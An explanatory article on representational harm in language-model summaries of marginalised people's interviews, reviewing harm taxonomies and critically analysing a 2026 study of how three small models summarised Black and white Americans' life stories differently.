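# Representational harm when AI models interpret marginalised people's accounts of their lives

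## What is representational harm, and how can a summary cause it?

Representational harm is harm that a system does through how it depicts, describes or fails to recognise people. Computing researchers distinguish it from allocative harm, which a system does by withholding a resource or opportunity, such as a loan, a job or asylum. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) reports a summary that could cause representational harm. A Black American told an interviewer about growing up in Black communities with few good encounters with white people, and a language model summarised the passage as showing a "hatred for white people".

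The idea of representational harm developed around search engines and photo software. It now also applies to interviews because researchers have begun to use language models to read people's accounts, meaning what people say about their own lives in an interview, an assessment or a statement.

### From interview to summary

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text and then train it further to follow instructions. To get a summary, a researcher gives the model a transcript and an instruction, such as to summarise the interview and list its main themes. The software picks one of the likely next pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the summary, including any list of themes, is complete.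 Because the choice is partly random, one transcript can yield several different summaries, so Subbiah and colleagues had each model summarise each interview five times.

This basic procedure does not compare the finished summary with the transcript, although a user can add such a check. The patterns the model picked up in training affect every draw, so a phrase that often goes with a certain kind of story becomes more likely to appear in the summary of any such story. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, call language models "normative machines" because users mostly see whatever the majority of the training text favours, even slightly.

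*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces skewed portrayals of social groups to several stages of a model's development. Developers filter training data for quality, and the filters tend to favour what less informed outsiders write about a group over what its members write about themselves. Later training can then narrow the range of a model's answers until it portrays the group one-dimensionally. These findings are about models in general. A model that summarises an interview also has several thousand of the speaker's own words to draw on, and only tests on interviews can show how much of the skew remains in its summaries.

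People who do this work usually call it thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning across interviews or other texts. It is slow. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 Black men admitted to a trauma centre near Washington with violent injuries. An anthropologist with long experience of the subject interviewed each man for about an hour in a private room, and two research assistants transcribed the recordings and removed identifying details before coding could start. A code is a short label, such as "distrust of police", that an analyst attaches to a passage to say what it is about. Analysts then group related codes into themes. In deductive coding, researchers fix the labels beforehand, so they can count how often a model picks the same label as a human coder. In inductive coding, the labels come from the material itself.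 When a model draws themes this way, there is no set of correct answers to check them against, which Subbiah and colleagues give as their reason for studying summaries and themes.

Two careful people can also read the same transcript and find different things in it. Social scientists call this positionality, the idea that an interpreter's background and relation to the speaker shape the meaning they find. Many papers include a statement in which the researchers describe themselves, so readers can take their backgrounds into account when weighing the findings. Subbiah and colleagues reprint one from a 2025 paper by Mayukha and colleagues. In it, one author mentions her immigrant parents and her work organising community dialogues about race, and another, a white man in his late sixties, mentions his childhood in a segregated midwestern city.

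According to *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a model lacks "a reliable social identity" and cannot account for its own reading in the way a human analyst can. Subbiah and colleagues suggest measuring the model's tendencies instead. Their "positionality portrait" is a table of these measurements that shows how a model shifts the accounts of different groups.

The speaker's variety of English matters too. Many Black Americans speak African American English, also called African American Language, which has its own rules. "She be working" means that she works regularly, whereas "she working" means that she is at work now. A reader who takes "be" for a mistake misses that difference. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) that many people still regard the variety as bad English, decades after linguists showed it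 to be grammatical, and that courts have misunderstood or disbelieved testimony from its speakers. At that time, programs that analysed grammar also worked less well on text with features of African American English, and programs that detected toxic language rated tweets with those features as more offensive.

Some of the research on summaries compares texts by number, and for this it needs embeddings. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, such that texts with related content get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, *a* and *b*:

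cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom cancels the effect of their lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction and score 1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. BERTScore, which Subbiah and colleagues use, applies this idea by matching each word of the summary to the closest word in the interview. A low score suggests that the summary departs from what the speaker talked about. A high score is weaker evidence that the summary is faithful, because "I was angry" and "I was never angry" contradict each other but have the same topic and nearly the same words.

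### Two kinds of harm

The distinction between allocative and representational harm comes from "The Problem With Bias", a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford presented it to a larger audience in a keynote the same year, reported by Gizmodo (2017). Her example of allocative harm was a hypothetical bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms, she said, occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anybody loses a resource. Google Photos caused this kind of harm when it labelled Black people as gorillas.

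Crawford also showed how representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Latanya Sweeney had found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement and hire someone else. In Crawford's view, the link between Blackness and crime is harmful even when it doesn't affect a hiring decision.

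Later papers tend to quote Blodgett and colleagues' definition, in which a system does representational harm when it shows some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or "fails to recognize their existence altogether". Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found the reasoning in many of them thin. About one in six named both a representational harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocative harm, usually in the screening of job applications. Many of these papers used the hypothetical allocative harm to justify the study without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues argue that this justification is unnecessary because representational harms are harmful in their own right. Language is one of the ways societies keep some groups below others, since labels for groups convey social rank and beliefs about how people talk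 turn into beliefs about the people.

That argument applies to interviews. A summary in a psychology study doesn't affect what resources the person interviewed receives. If only lost resources counted as harm, a summary that described someone as hating white people, when they had only said they had few good encounters with them as a child, would have harmed nobody. When an official reads a summary before deciding a claim, the summary can cause both representational harm and a loss of resources.

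### The types

In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out types of representational harm that several later lists build on. They studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to photographs. Taggers and summarisers both pick out what is salient and drop the rest, but applying these types to summaries of interviews is still an inference.

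Katzman and colleagues name four types:

- **Reifying** a social group means treating it as natural and fixed, although people contest its boundaries and the boundaries change. Software that sorts faces into two genders does this.
- **Stereotyping** applies an over-general belief about a group that helps to hold the group down, as when a tagger labels women doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** suggests that members of a group deserve less respect. Slurs do so openly. A tagger that labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" does so by making light of a tradition.
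- **Erasing** is a failure to recognise a group or the things that belong to its life. A tagger with words for Christian objects and no word for a menorah erases Judaism.

Software that puts people into categories without their awareness or consent denies them the ability to identify themselves. Katzman and colleagues treat this separately from the four types, as a harm to the individual that can give rise to any of them. Wang, Barocas and colleagues, who worked from an earlier version of the list, count it as a fifth type in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022).

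Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified six types. The additional type is alienation, which occurs when a system ignores the relevance of people's group membership to what is going on, especially if the group has suffered an injustice. There is little support for treating alienation as a separate type, because Shelby and colleagues found the idea spelled out only in the early version of Katzman and colleagues' list. The published version includes it under erasing and gives the example of a tagger that labels a photograph of suffragists marching "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are correct, but they leave out that this is a suffrage march.

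Alienation should be named separately when discussing interviews, because people who describe racism or persecution are often explaining why something happened to them. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study in human-robot interaction, reports a case in which a participant spoke of "ableism", meaning prejudice against disabled people, and the model's code replaced it with "discrimination". The study calls this change "semantic sanitisation". The model added nothing unrelated, but it turned an account of harm specific to disabled people into a generic one.

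### One account and six faulty lines

The following account is invented. The speaker is a nurse in New York, and Crop Over is the summer festival of Barbados.

> People put me down as African American. I say Bajan, because my parents came from Barbados and I go back every summer for Crop Over. I've worked nights at that hospital for nineteen years. The guards be stopping me at the door to see my badge, and the white nurses walk right past. I put in for charge nurse four times. The fourth time I told them it was racism, and they sent me on a communication course. I was tired, not angry.

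Each line in the middle column, also invented, could stand in a model's summary of it.

| Type | Faulty line | What the account has |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | "An African American nurse looks back on her career." | She rejects that label and calls herself Bajan. |
| Reifying | "Her story reflects the natural distance between Black and white staff." | Guards stop her and let her white colleagues through. |
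| Stereotyping | "An angry Black woman clashes with her managers." | She was tired, and she denies that she was angry. |
| Demeaning | "In broken English, she complains about hospital security." | "Be stopping" is correct African American English and means that the checks keep happening. |
| Erasing | "She takes a holiday every summer." | She goes to Barbados for Crop Over. |
| Alienating | "She had difficulties with badge checks and promotion, and took a communication course." | She gives the reason for the difficulties, which is racism. |

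These types of harm can overlap, as when "African American" imposes a category on the nurse and also erases Barbados. Some of the lines are also harder for a reader to catch than others. The transcript flatly contradicts "angry", but the alienating line would pass a fact-by-fact check because the badge checks, the promotion and the course are all in the account.

Praise can also cause representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) classes "glorifying", which reduces a group to a flattering trait, as a form of demeaning. Its sample sentence praises a group for being "so brave in the face of so much adversity". If the model listed "resilience" as the main theme of the nurse's account, it would turn her grievance and tiredness into a story of triumph.

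But she has stayed for nineteen years, and a fair-minded reader might call that resilience. One summary cannot show whether a stereotype is at work. Testing for one would require many summaries, to see whether the model describes Black women as resilient more readily than other people with similar stories. Katzman and colleagues describe this kind of test for image taggers, along with another that changes a single detail of the input and checks whether the tags change. They judge that each of the five families of measurement they reviewed can detect all four types of harm, but that none is definitive. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) notes that developers struggle to apply such measures, partly because the concepts are abstract and contested.

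Remedies can also conflict. An instruction never to mention race would remove the reifying line from the table but make the alienating line almost certain. Katzman and colleagues found the same conflict in image tagging. Removing the tags for social groups stops the software from fixing people in categories, but it also hides groups whose injuries need naming. They argue that the choice should depend on how the system is used. A social media platform might drop some tags to avoid stereotyping, while the makers of a tool that describes images to blind people might judge erasure to be worse. By that reasoning, a summary of an interview about racism ought to name race.

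### Where the harm lies

Chien and Danks define representational harm as changes in people's thoughts, feelings and emotions that may leave someone worse off. They call most existing definitions "behaviorist" because they cover what an observer can see, such as derogatory language or discrimination, but not what happens in people's minds. Chien and Danks consider visible behaviour at most a symptom of the harm, so they think it is a mistake to locate the harm in a summary's wording, as the table does.

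They illustrate this with a loan applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk but still suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm. But if the rating is wrong and the applicant comes to think less of themselves because of it, the rating has caused representational harm.

Two of their arguments are reasons not to simply count bad outputs. First, most definitions assume that skewed portrayals make society worse without showing how, so they leave open whether a portrayal causes an inequality or just reflects one. Second, a negative association may sometimes be permissible. A model that depicts people with less education as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately, and removing the association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need.

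For evidence Chien and Danks turn to psychology, which already has questionnaires for stress, social anxiety and regret over decisions. They admit the difficulties. A researcher would have to question people both before and after they met the output, and might have to follow them for years. Interviews add another problem, which is that the speaker may never see the summary. The nurse cannot feel hurt by a line she has not read. On this view the harm would then have to come through readers, for example a student who works through forty summaries of this kind and begins to expect anger from Black women. (Philosophers use a different term, epistemic injustice, for a wrong done to someone as a knower, such as giving their word too little credit.)

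Corvi and colleagues try to separate the wording of an output from its consequences. They use speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by saying things. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words in their order, the illocution is the request the speaker makes with them, and the perlocution is whatever happens as a result, whether or not anyone passes the salt. Because a model has no intentions, Corvi and colleagues base the meaning of its output on how a human reader interprets it. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutions. The harm is the perlocution that follows, when a harmful social hierarchy becomes more firmly fixed.

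The framework gives tighter definitions. A stereotyping output presents members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and it treats some trait as a test of genuine membership. A demeaning output disempowers a group by setting it apart, without treating a trait as a test of membership. An erasing output presents a social hierarchy as simpler, or the people in it as more alike, than they are. Corvi and colleagues classify alienation as a form of erasing, and they treat reifying as a consequence of the other acts rather than a separate type.

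The views differ on the line about the nurse's badge checks, promotion and communication course. Katzman and colleagues would class it as erasing, and Shelby and colleagues would class it as alienating. Chien and Danks would ask whose thoughts or feelings it had changed. Corvi and colleagues would call it an erasing act whose harm is the racial hierarchy it helps to entrench.

Corvi and colleagues' division is the most practical one for interview summaries because it matches each question to the evidence that can answer it. The transcript and the summary are enough to judge what a summary does to an account. Only a study of readers or of the speaker can show what it leads to. But the framework is less strict about consequences than this division suggests. Corvi and colleagues hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched as soon as a system reproduces it in an output, which would make even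 an unopened summary harmful. Chien and Danks's demand for a causal link applies fully to that step. Because the framework is theoretical, it has no measurements to support the step.

Researchers also disagree about who suffers the harm. Katzman and colleagues say that representational harms concern a group's standing, and so affect all its members rather than specific individuals. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, look instead at harm to the individual, whatever groups the person belongs to. Corvi and colleagues allow for both and use a separate term, "harms of individual characterization", for insults that draw on no wider hierarchy, such as name-calling within a family. An interview summary can harm both the individual and the group in one sentence. For example, "An angry Black woman clashes with her managers" misdescribes one nurse and repeats an old stereotype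 of Black women.

### A speaker to check against

Some research on bias in language models studies invented people. Researchers ask a model to answer a poll as a member of some group would, or to argue from that group's perspective, and critics then check the output for caricature. No real person can contradict that output. If a model makes up an angry Black nurse, nobody can show that the nurse was tired rather than angry, so critics have to compare many invented characters to show that the model is stereotyping.

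Wang and colleagues explain that a demeaning word in an image caption is visible from the caption alone, but noticing that the caption has left a person out requires knowing that the person was in the picture. Erasing and alienating are types of harm that work by omission, so detecting them in a summary of an interview requires the transcript. In an example from Subbiah and colleagues' interviews, a model's summary stated that a man's entire life had revolved around addiction. The transcript shows that he had described early success at school and then a slide into addiction that he connected to his family, so the summary left out the first part of his story.

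Elstner and Potthast have turned this kind of comparison into a method for checking automated decisions. They compare the data a system uses to make a decision about someone with that person's written description of themselves, and look for mismatches. For example, a bank's form may ask how long an applicant has been in their current job, which counts against anyone who has recently changed jobs, even if their finances are sound. Elstner and Potthast have not yet tested the method with real applicants, only on 30,000 synthetic self-descriptions derived from a German credit dataset with data from the 1970s. In interviews, people describe themselves before the system produces its version, so nobody has to collect extra data to compare the two.

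A transcript is still an imperfect standard. It records answers to the questions an interviewer chose to ask, and it loses tone of voice. Readers can use it to show that "angry" is false, but they have to judge whether nineteen years of night shifts or four failed applications should lead the summary. Human analysts make such judgements too, and their own backgrounds can influence them. Some researchers therefore use member checking, which means asking the people they interviewed whether an interpretation is right. The nurse could tell them whether the tiredness was the point of her story or an aside.

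## Do models summarise Black and white interviewees' life stories differently?

Three small language models summarised Black and white interviewees' life stories differently in tests that Subbiah and colleagues published in April 2026, although many of the differences were slight and they varied from model to model. The researchers were computer scientists at Columbia University and psychologists at Northwestern University. Their study appears to be the only one so far that compares models' summaries of real people's life stories with the originals and breaks the results down by the speaker's race.

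### The interviews and the prompt

The stories come from the Foley Longitudinal Study of Adulthood, in which psychologists interviewed Americans every year for nine years, starting in 2008. Subbiah and colleagues used the part of each first-year interview where the interviewer asks the person to imagine their life as a book and go through its chapters. Their software failed to find this part in some transcripts, which left 154 interviews. About 43% of the participants were Black and 57% white, and nearly two thirds were women. The life-chapters part averages about 3,500 words, of which the interviewee speaks about 3,000.

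The transcripts are not public, so they are very unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The privacy agreement that protects them ruled out commercial models that run on a company's own servers, so the team ran three freely downloadable models from 2024 on secure machines: Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's parameter count (the number of values that training adjusts) in billions. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

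The team told each model that it was an expert at summarising interviews and asked it to answer "How does this person find meaning in life?" in five to seven sentences, then list the person's core values, which the team treated as the themes. Each model did this five times per interview. The team then repeated the process with a sentence added to the prompt identifying the interviewee as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. This produced 4,620 summaries (two prompt versions × three models × five samples × 154 interviews), and the team removed any that lacked either the answer or the list of values.

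Without the added sentence, a model can only pick up race and gender from what the speaker says and how they say it. If the summaries of Black and white interviewees then differ, the cause may be the model or differences in the stories the two groups told. The added sentence allows a cleaner comparison because only the stated identity changes, while the transcript and the model stay the same.

### How the measures work

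The first measure is how close a summary stays to the interview. ROUGE scores count shared words, either singly or in the same order, and BERTScore compares meanings through embeddings. Subbiah and colleagues used the "precision" form of these scores, which asks how much of the summary has a counterpart in the interview and ignores how much of the interview the summary leaves out. For each group they averaged twice, first over a person's five summaries and then over the people:

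similarity of a group = mean over interviews of [mean over five summaries of *f*(summary, interview)]

Here *f* is whichever score they were using.

The second measure is the shift in psychological states. Subbiah and colleagues took it with three tools. LIWC is a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, work and leisure, and gives each category's share of a text. The VAD lexicon rates words for valence (happy against sad), arousal (excited against bored) and dominance (powerful against weak). The last tool uses embeddings to place a text on two scales, warmth and competence, which psychologists use to describe stereotypes of social groups. If *i* is the interview's score on one of these and *s* is the average score of its five summaries, then

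shift = 2(*s* − *i*) / (|*s*| + |*i*|)

If family words make up 2% of an interview and 3% of its summaries, the shift is 2(0.03 − 0.02) / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and shifts can range from −2 to 2. The team averaged the shifts for each group and compared the averages.

Dividing by the average of the two scores puts rare and common categories on one scale, but it also means that a few words can change the result a lot when texts are short. If family words make up 2% of 3,000 words of speech and 3% of a 150-word summary, there are sixty in the speech and four or five in the summary. One more "mother" in each summary would raise the shift from 0.4 to almost 0.6. If the interview has no words in a category, a single such word in a summary produces the maximum score of 2.

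The third measure is the shift in themes. For each speaker, the team checked whether a theme such as "personal growth" appeared in any of the five lists made with the demographic sentence, and whether it appeared in any of the five made without it:

shift = (speakers who have the theme with the sentence − speakers who have it without) / all speakers in the group

If a theme appears for three of four speakers without the sentence and for one of them with it, the shift is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. A theme counts as present if it appears in at least one of five lists, so the measure misses a theme that falls from five lists to one. It also counts each word or phrase as a separate theme, so a model that switched from "personal growth" to "self-discovery" would seem to have dropped growth.

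Subbiah and colleagues then put the statistically significant results for each model into a coloured grid called the positionality portrait. For the first two measures, a tile is darkest when the summaries raise an attribute more for one group than for all three others. For themes, the shade reflects how unlikely the result would be by chance. Neither shade shows the size of the difference, so a dark tile may represent a small difference.

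### What changed with the speaker

Summaries shared about as many words with the interviews of every group. The differences appeared in meaning, in psychological tone and in the themes.

| | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness in meaning | White men above Black men and Black women | White men above white women | Black men below every other group |
| Rise in warmth | Larger for Black men and Black women | Larger for Black men | Larger for Black men |
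| Themes after the prompt stated race and gender | Growth or self-awareness down for Black men; perseverance down for Black women | Growth or self-awareness down for Black men; hard work up for white men and down for white women | Growth or self-awareness down for Black men |

White women often scored as low as Black interviewees on closeness in meaning. If the models' trouble with African American English explained the whole gap, white women should have scored like white men. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because white men are overrepresented in American training data.

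Summaries of white men showed the largest relative gains in competence and made their stories sound happier than the interviews did. Together with the extra warmth for Black men, these results fit an old stereotype of Black people as likeable but less capable. However, both Llama models also raised dominance, the score for power and control, for Black men, which fits the stereotype poorly.

White interviewees' summaries gained more words about family and social life than Black interviewees' summaries, and Black men's summaries often gained the fewest family words. The summaries also emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. Subbiah and colleagues think the work words probably reflect the strenuous side of these Black women's lives, because themes such as hard work and perseverance did not increase alongside those words. This is a guess, because word counts don't show whether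 a summary describes pride in a career or exhaustion.

A difference between groups is not necessarily a distortion. Faith appeared more often among the themes for Black interviewees even without the demographic sentence. But 71% of Black interviewees had described themselves as very spiritual and 43% as very religious, compared with 26% and 11% of white participants, so a model that found equal amounts of faith in both groups would have been wrong.

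The results with the added sentence therefore matter most. When the prompt identified a speaker as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list growth, personal growth or self-awareness among his values, although his words were the same. In earlier work with human readers, the psychologist Dan McAdams, a co-author of the 2026 study, and his colleagues were surprised to find that African American adults told more strongly redemptive stories than white adults, according to Northwestern University's *thinking of your life as a novel* (2015). In redemptive stories, something bad leads to something good. Redemption and growth are related but separate ideas, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other, but the earlier work gives no sign that Black adults' stories contain less growth.

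The result could be due to chance. The portraits cover each model's twenty most common themes, which makes about 240 comparisons across four groups and three models. At the usual 5% threshold, about twelve of these would look significant by chance, and Subbiah and colleagues report no correction for this. The agreement between the three models makes chance less likely, but all three were given the same interviews, two come from the same developer, and a drop in any of three related themes counted as agreement. The sample also included few Black men. There were about two dozen if men made up the same share of Black and white participants, so each one would move the figure by about four percentage points.

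The team also never changed a speaker's race or gender, for example by presenting a white man's transcript as a Black man's, or the reverse. Swapping these labels would separate the effect of the words "Black man" from the effect of mentioning any identity, and from anything particular to these men's stories.

Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the significant differences are small and that some of the models may be "good enough" for practical use. For these interviews, however, they consider the models less suitable for comparing experiences across racial groups or for studying men's emotions.

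### What the psychologists saw

Automatic scores can pick up differences that no reader would notice, so the team also had people rate the summaries. The raters were three psychology research students, one doctoral and two undergraduate, who were already working with the Foley interviews. They read eight interviews in full, two from each combination of race and gender, and then judged summaries made without the demographic sentence. They scored accuracy, warmth of tone and the speaker's apparent competence from 1 to 4, and ticked a box if they saw a racial or gender stereotype. Each cell below gives the result for Black interviewees first, then for white interviewees.

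| Black / white interviewees | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 2.88 / 2.54 | 2.92 / 3.33 | 2.71 / 2.71 |
| Warmth | 2.75 / 2.83 | 2.25 / 2.75 | 2.12 / 2.08 |
| Competence | 3.33 / 3.46 | 2.79 / 3.67 | 2.96 / 2.92 |
| Racial stereotypes | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 21% / 0% |
| Gender stereotypes | 0% / 33% | 8% / 33% | 21% / 25% |

Llama 8B produced the widest gaps between Black and white interviewees. Its summaries made white interviewees look much more competent and were more faithful to their accounts. Llama 3B's summaries were more faithful to Black interviewees' accounts, and Qwen 7B's differed little between the two groups on the first three questions.

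The students judged competence from the summary alone, so a gap between Black and white interviewees could reflect differences in their lives. All three models summarised the same eight interviews, but the gap in competence was 0.88 points with Llama 8B, 0.13 with Llama 3B and slightly reversed with Qwen 7B. The interviewees' lives cannot explain why the gap varied so much between models, though chance might, since there were only four Black and four white interviewees.

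The percentages for racial stereotypes come from even less data. The published averages fit a design in which the students rated one summary per model for each interview. Two or three students rated each of the four Black interviewees' summaries, so the 8% for Llama 3B would be one tick from one of three raters, since (1/3)/4 = 0.083. The 21% for each of the other models would be two ticks, since (1/2 + 1/3)/4 = 0.208. On this reading, the whole finding about racial stereotypes depends on five ticks, though none of them was for a white interviewee's summary.

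With all three models, the students marked gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men than of women. Subbiah and colleagues had not expected this, and they conclude that harmful shifts affect Black men in particular. The ratings only partly support that conclusion. With Llama 3B and Qwen 7B, every racial stereotype the students marked was in a summary of a Black woman, and most gender stereotypes were in summaries of white interviewees.

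Agreement between the students was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Two students gave the same rating 58% of the time, and they agreed on whether the rating was in the upper or lower half of the scale 74% of the time.

The ratings also fail to confirm the automatic warmth scores. The software's scores rose most for Black men with all three models, but the students rated both Llama models' summaries as less warm for Black interviewees than for white ones, and all three models' summaries as less warm for men than for women. Part of the conflict may arise because the software measured how much the language changed from interview to summary, while the students judged only whether the summary had a warm tone. A summary of a guarded man's interview can be warmer than the interview itself and still less warm than the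 summary of a talkative woman's. Because the two measures capture different things, the ratings cannot be used to check the finding that warmth rose most for Black men.

The students also rated how comprehensive each summary was and whether it left out anything significant. The team discarded both sets of ratings because the students thought that the models had summarised entire interviews, when the models had seen only the life-chapters part. These would have been the study's most useful ratings, because erasing and alienating happen through omission, and the study has no other scores for it.

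### The stories behind the scores

The remaining evidence on omission is a set of examples. In the "hatred for white people" case, the interviewee described a neighbourhood and who was in it. The model turned this into a statement about the interviewee's feelings, attributing the hostility to the interviewee instead of their surroundings. A psychologist who relied on the summary could record this person as hostile to white people, and the error would enter the study's findings about how Black Americans talk about race.

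The summary's claim that a man's entire life had revolved around addiction is harder to catch. Addiction was in the transcript, so a check for invented facts might flag only the word "entire". The summary left out how he went from early success at school to addiction, which is a serious loss for this kind of research because the purpose of the Foley study is to learn how people connect one part of their lives with the next. Subbiah and colleagues do not give this man's race, so his case can't count as evidence of a racial difference.

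The students' written comments repeatedly mentioned painful events that the models had skipped or played down. One interview's summaries left out a brother's death. A summary of another interview mentioned a father's violent murder matter-of-factly. One woman had spoken at length about being molested as a child, but the summary did not mention it. The pattern remained after Subbiah and colleagues removed comments that only made sense for a whole interview. They suspect that safety training may be responsible, and tests on accounts of violence can examine this more directly.

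Cutting 3,000 words to seven sentences inevitably loses some content, and the instruction to focus on meaning in life favours uplifting material. The study did not measure what a person would leave out under the same instructions. It prints one human-written summary beside one by Llama 8B, both about a woman born in the 1950s. The human-written one keeps the woman's chapter titles and reports that she found the training for her first job so overwhelming that she turned the job down. Llama's says she worked in various administrative roles and "eventually became a top performer", and lists determination, resilience and gratitude among the themes. The human-written summary is also much longer, so the comparison only illustrates the positive slant.

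In *I want to lift my people up*, Mayukha, Guzman and colleagues (2024) searched life-story interviews with 70 middle-aged Black Americans for scenes that dealt with race, although no question had asked about it. They found 460, with at least one in every interview. From these scenes the researchers drew seven themes, including "Community of Care", "Activism", "Encounter with Racism" and "Systemic Racism". For comparison, the three themes the models listed most often across all speakers were resilience, family and personal growth.

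Mayukha and colleagues used a keyword search to look for race specifically, whereas the prompt asked the models for core values, and few people would call systemic racism a value. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the models overlooked race. But the contrast shows how much the results depend on the question. A researcher who used this prompt to learn what matters in Black Americans' life stories would probably get a list that could describe almost anyone.

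### What a portrait covers

A positionality portrait therefore describes a model together with a prompt and a set of interviews. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a model's position builds up in layers, starting with the texts it learned from and followed by later training, the hidden instructions a company adds, the application around it and the conversation itself. At each layer, they distinguish the builders' own position, the behaviour the builders intended and the behaviour that results. Subbiah and colleagues measured resulting behaviour under one set of instructions. The same Llama model could produce a different portrait inside a commercial interview-analysis product with its own instructions.

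Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer "positionality" to "bias" because bias is always a deviation from some standard, and ordinary chatbot use doesn't provide one. Subbiah and colleagues' design partly avoids this problem because each summary can be compared with the interview, and summaries made with the demographic sentence can be compared with those made without it. Their work therefore provides evidence of bias in the ordinary sense as well as describing a position.

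*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) also gives direct evidence that results from a single prompt can mislead. The researchers studied how bias changes when developers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and they asked the same questions with five different wordings. Compression changed the rate of biased answers in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of 50 cases. Their task was multiple choice, and summaries may be more or less sensitive to wording, but Subbiah and colleagues' results also need to be tested with several wordings.

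The sample also limits the findings. *Narrative Self-Transcendence*, a study of how life stories change in late midlife, describes a sample that is probably the same group as the Foley participants, because its proportions by race and gender match theirs so closely. Median household income in that sample was $75,000 to $100,000, and the median participant had a college degree. The portraits may look different for poorer or less educated speakers, or for people whose speech is further from the English that dominates training data.

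### Are larger models more biased?

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may summarise better and yet pick up subtler biases. They base this on the stereotype ratings, where Llama 3B did best, but this evidence is too weak to support the claim. For racial stereotypes, Llama 3B and Llama 8B probably differ by only one tick (one versus two). The models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. Both are tiny by current standards, and any trend between 3 and 8 billion parameters could stop or reverse well before the sizes of current commercial models.

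*AfriStereo* (2025) measured how often eleven models preferred a stereotype about African people to its opposite. The same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the strongest preference for stereotypes, at 0.78. Choosing between ready-made statements differs from summarising a life, and a model can evidently look good on one task and bad on the other.

Paxton and colleagues' results suggest a reason why a weaker model may look less biased. Only some of their questions give enough information to answer, and in the main tests the models could choose "unknown". Larger models answered more questions correctly (the Qwen3 family went from 49% at 0.6 billion parameters to 89% at 8 billion), but bias did not consistently rise or fall with size. Compression lowered the rate of biased answers in 26 of the 50 cases, and in 20 of those 26 the model also became more likely to answer "unknown" when the text contained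 the answer. Something similar could happen in summaries, though nobody has tested whether it explains the ratings. Llama 3B's summaries were less faithful overall than Llama 8B's (2.71 against 3.12), and a vague summary has fewer places for a stereotype to show.

Other work finds that the effect of model size depends on the task. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same material in two forms. One form asked about a single person, for example whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and the other made the model choose between Mary and James. When models had to choose, larger ones had significantly stronger preferences in nine of 15 combinations of test and social category, compared with only one of 15 when they judged one person at a time. Summarising a single interview is closer to judging Mary alone. Asking a model how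 Black and white interviewees' stories differ requires a comparison, so by analogy a researcher who does this might see more bias with larger models.

*Melange* (2026) reports that, among models that handle both images and text, larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL were consistently fairer than small ones, but other model families did not follow this pattern. There is no general rule linking size to fairness, so researchers need to test several sizes of one model on interviews to learn whether size affects the summaries.

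### Evidence from larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the life-story tests on current large models. The nearest experiment had more reassuring results. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarise 70 short requests, such as applications for a loan or a visa, each with points for and against. They varied only the applicant's age, gender and background. The six backgrounds included African American and European American. A script then masked the demographic words in the summaries, and the model decided each request from the masked version. If a summary had been slanted for or against a group, the chance of a "yes" should have shifted.

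Huijzer and Chen found no significant effect of background or gender. They found one effect of age, with GPT-3.5 in English, but think it may be a fluke. The summaries' length, sentiment and overlap with the original also hardly varied between groups. But when the same models decided the requests directly, without a summary, they treated groups differently and most often favoured African American applicants.

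The experiment swapped identities and used thousands of prompts, two strengths that the life-story study lacks. But another model wrote the requests, which are about 120 words each and contain no real person's way of speaking and no painful memories. The main test also detects only a slant that changes the chance of a "yes". It could miss the kind of change Subbiah and colleagues found, because dropping "growth" from the summary of a Black man's life might not affect his chance of a loan. Both OpenAI models are also several generations old.

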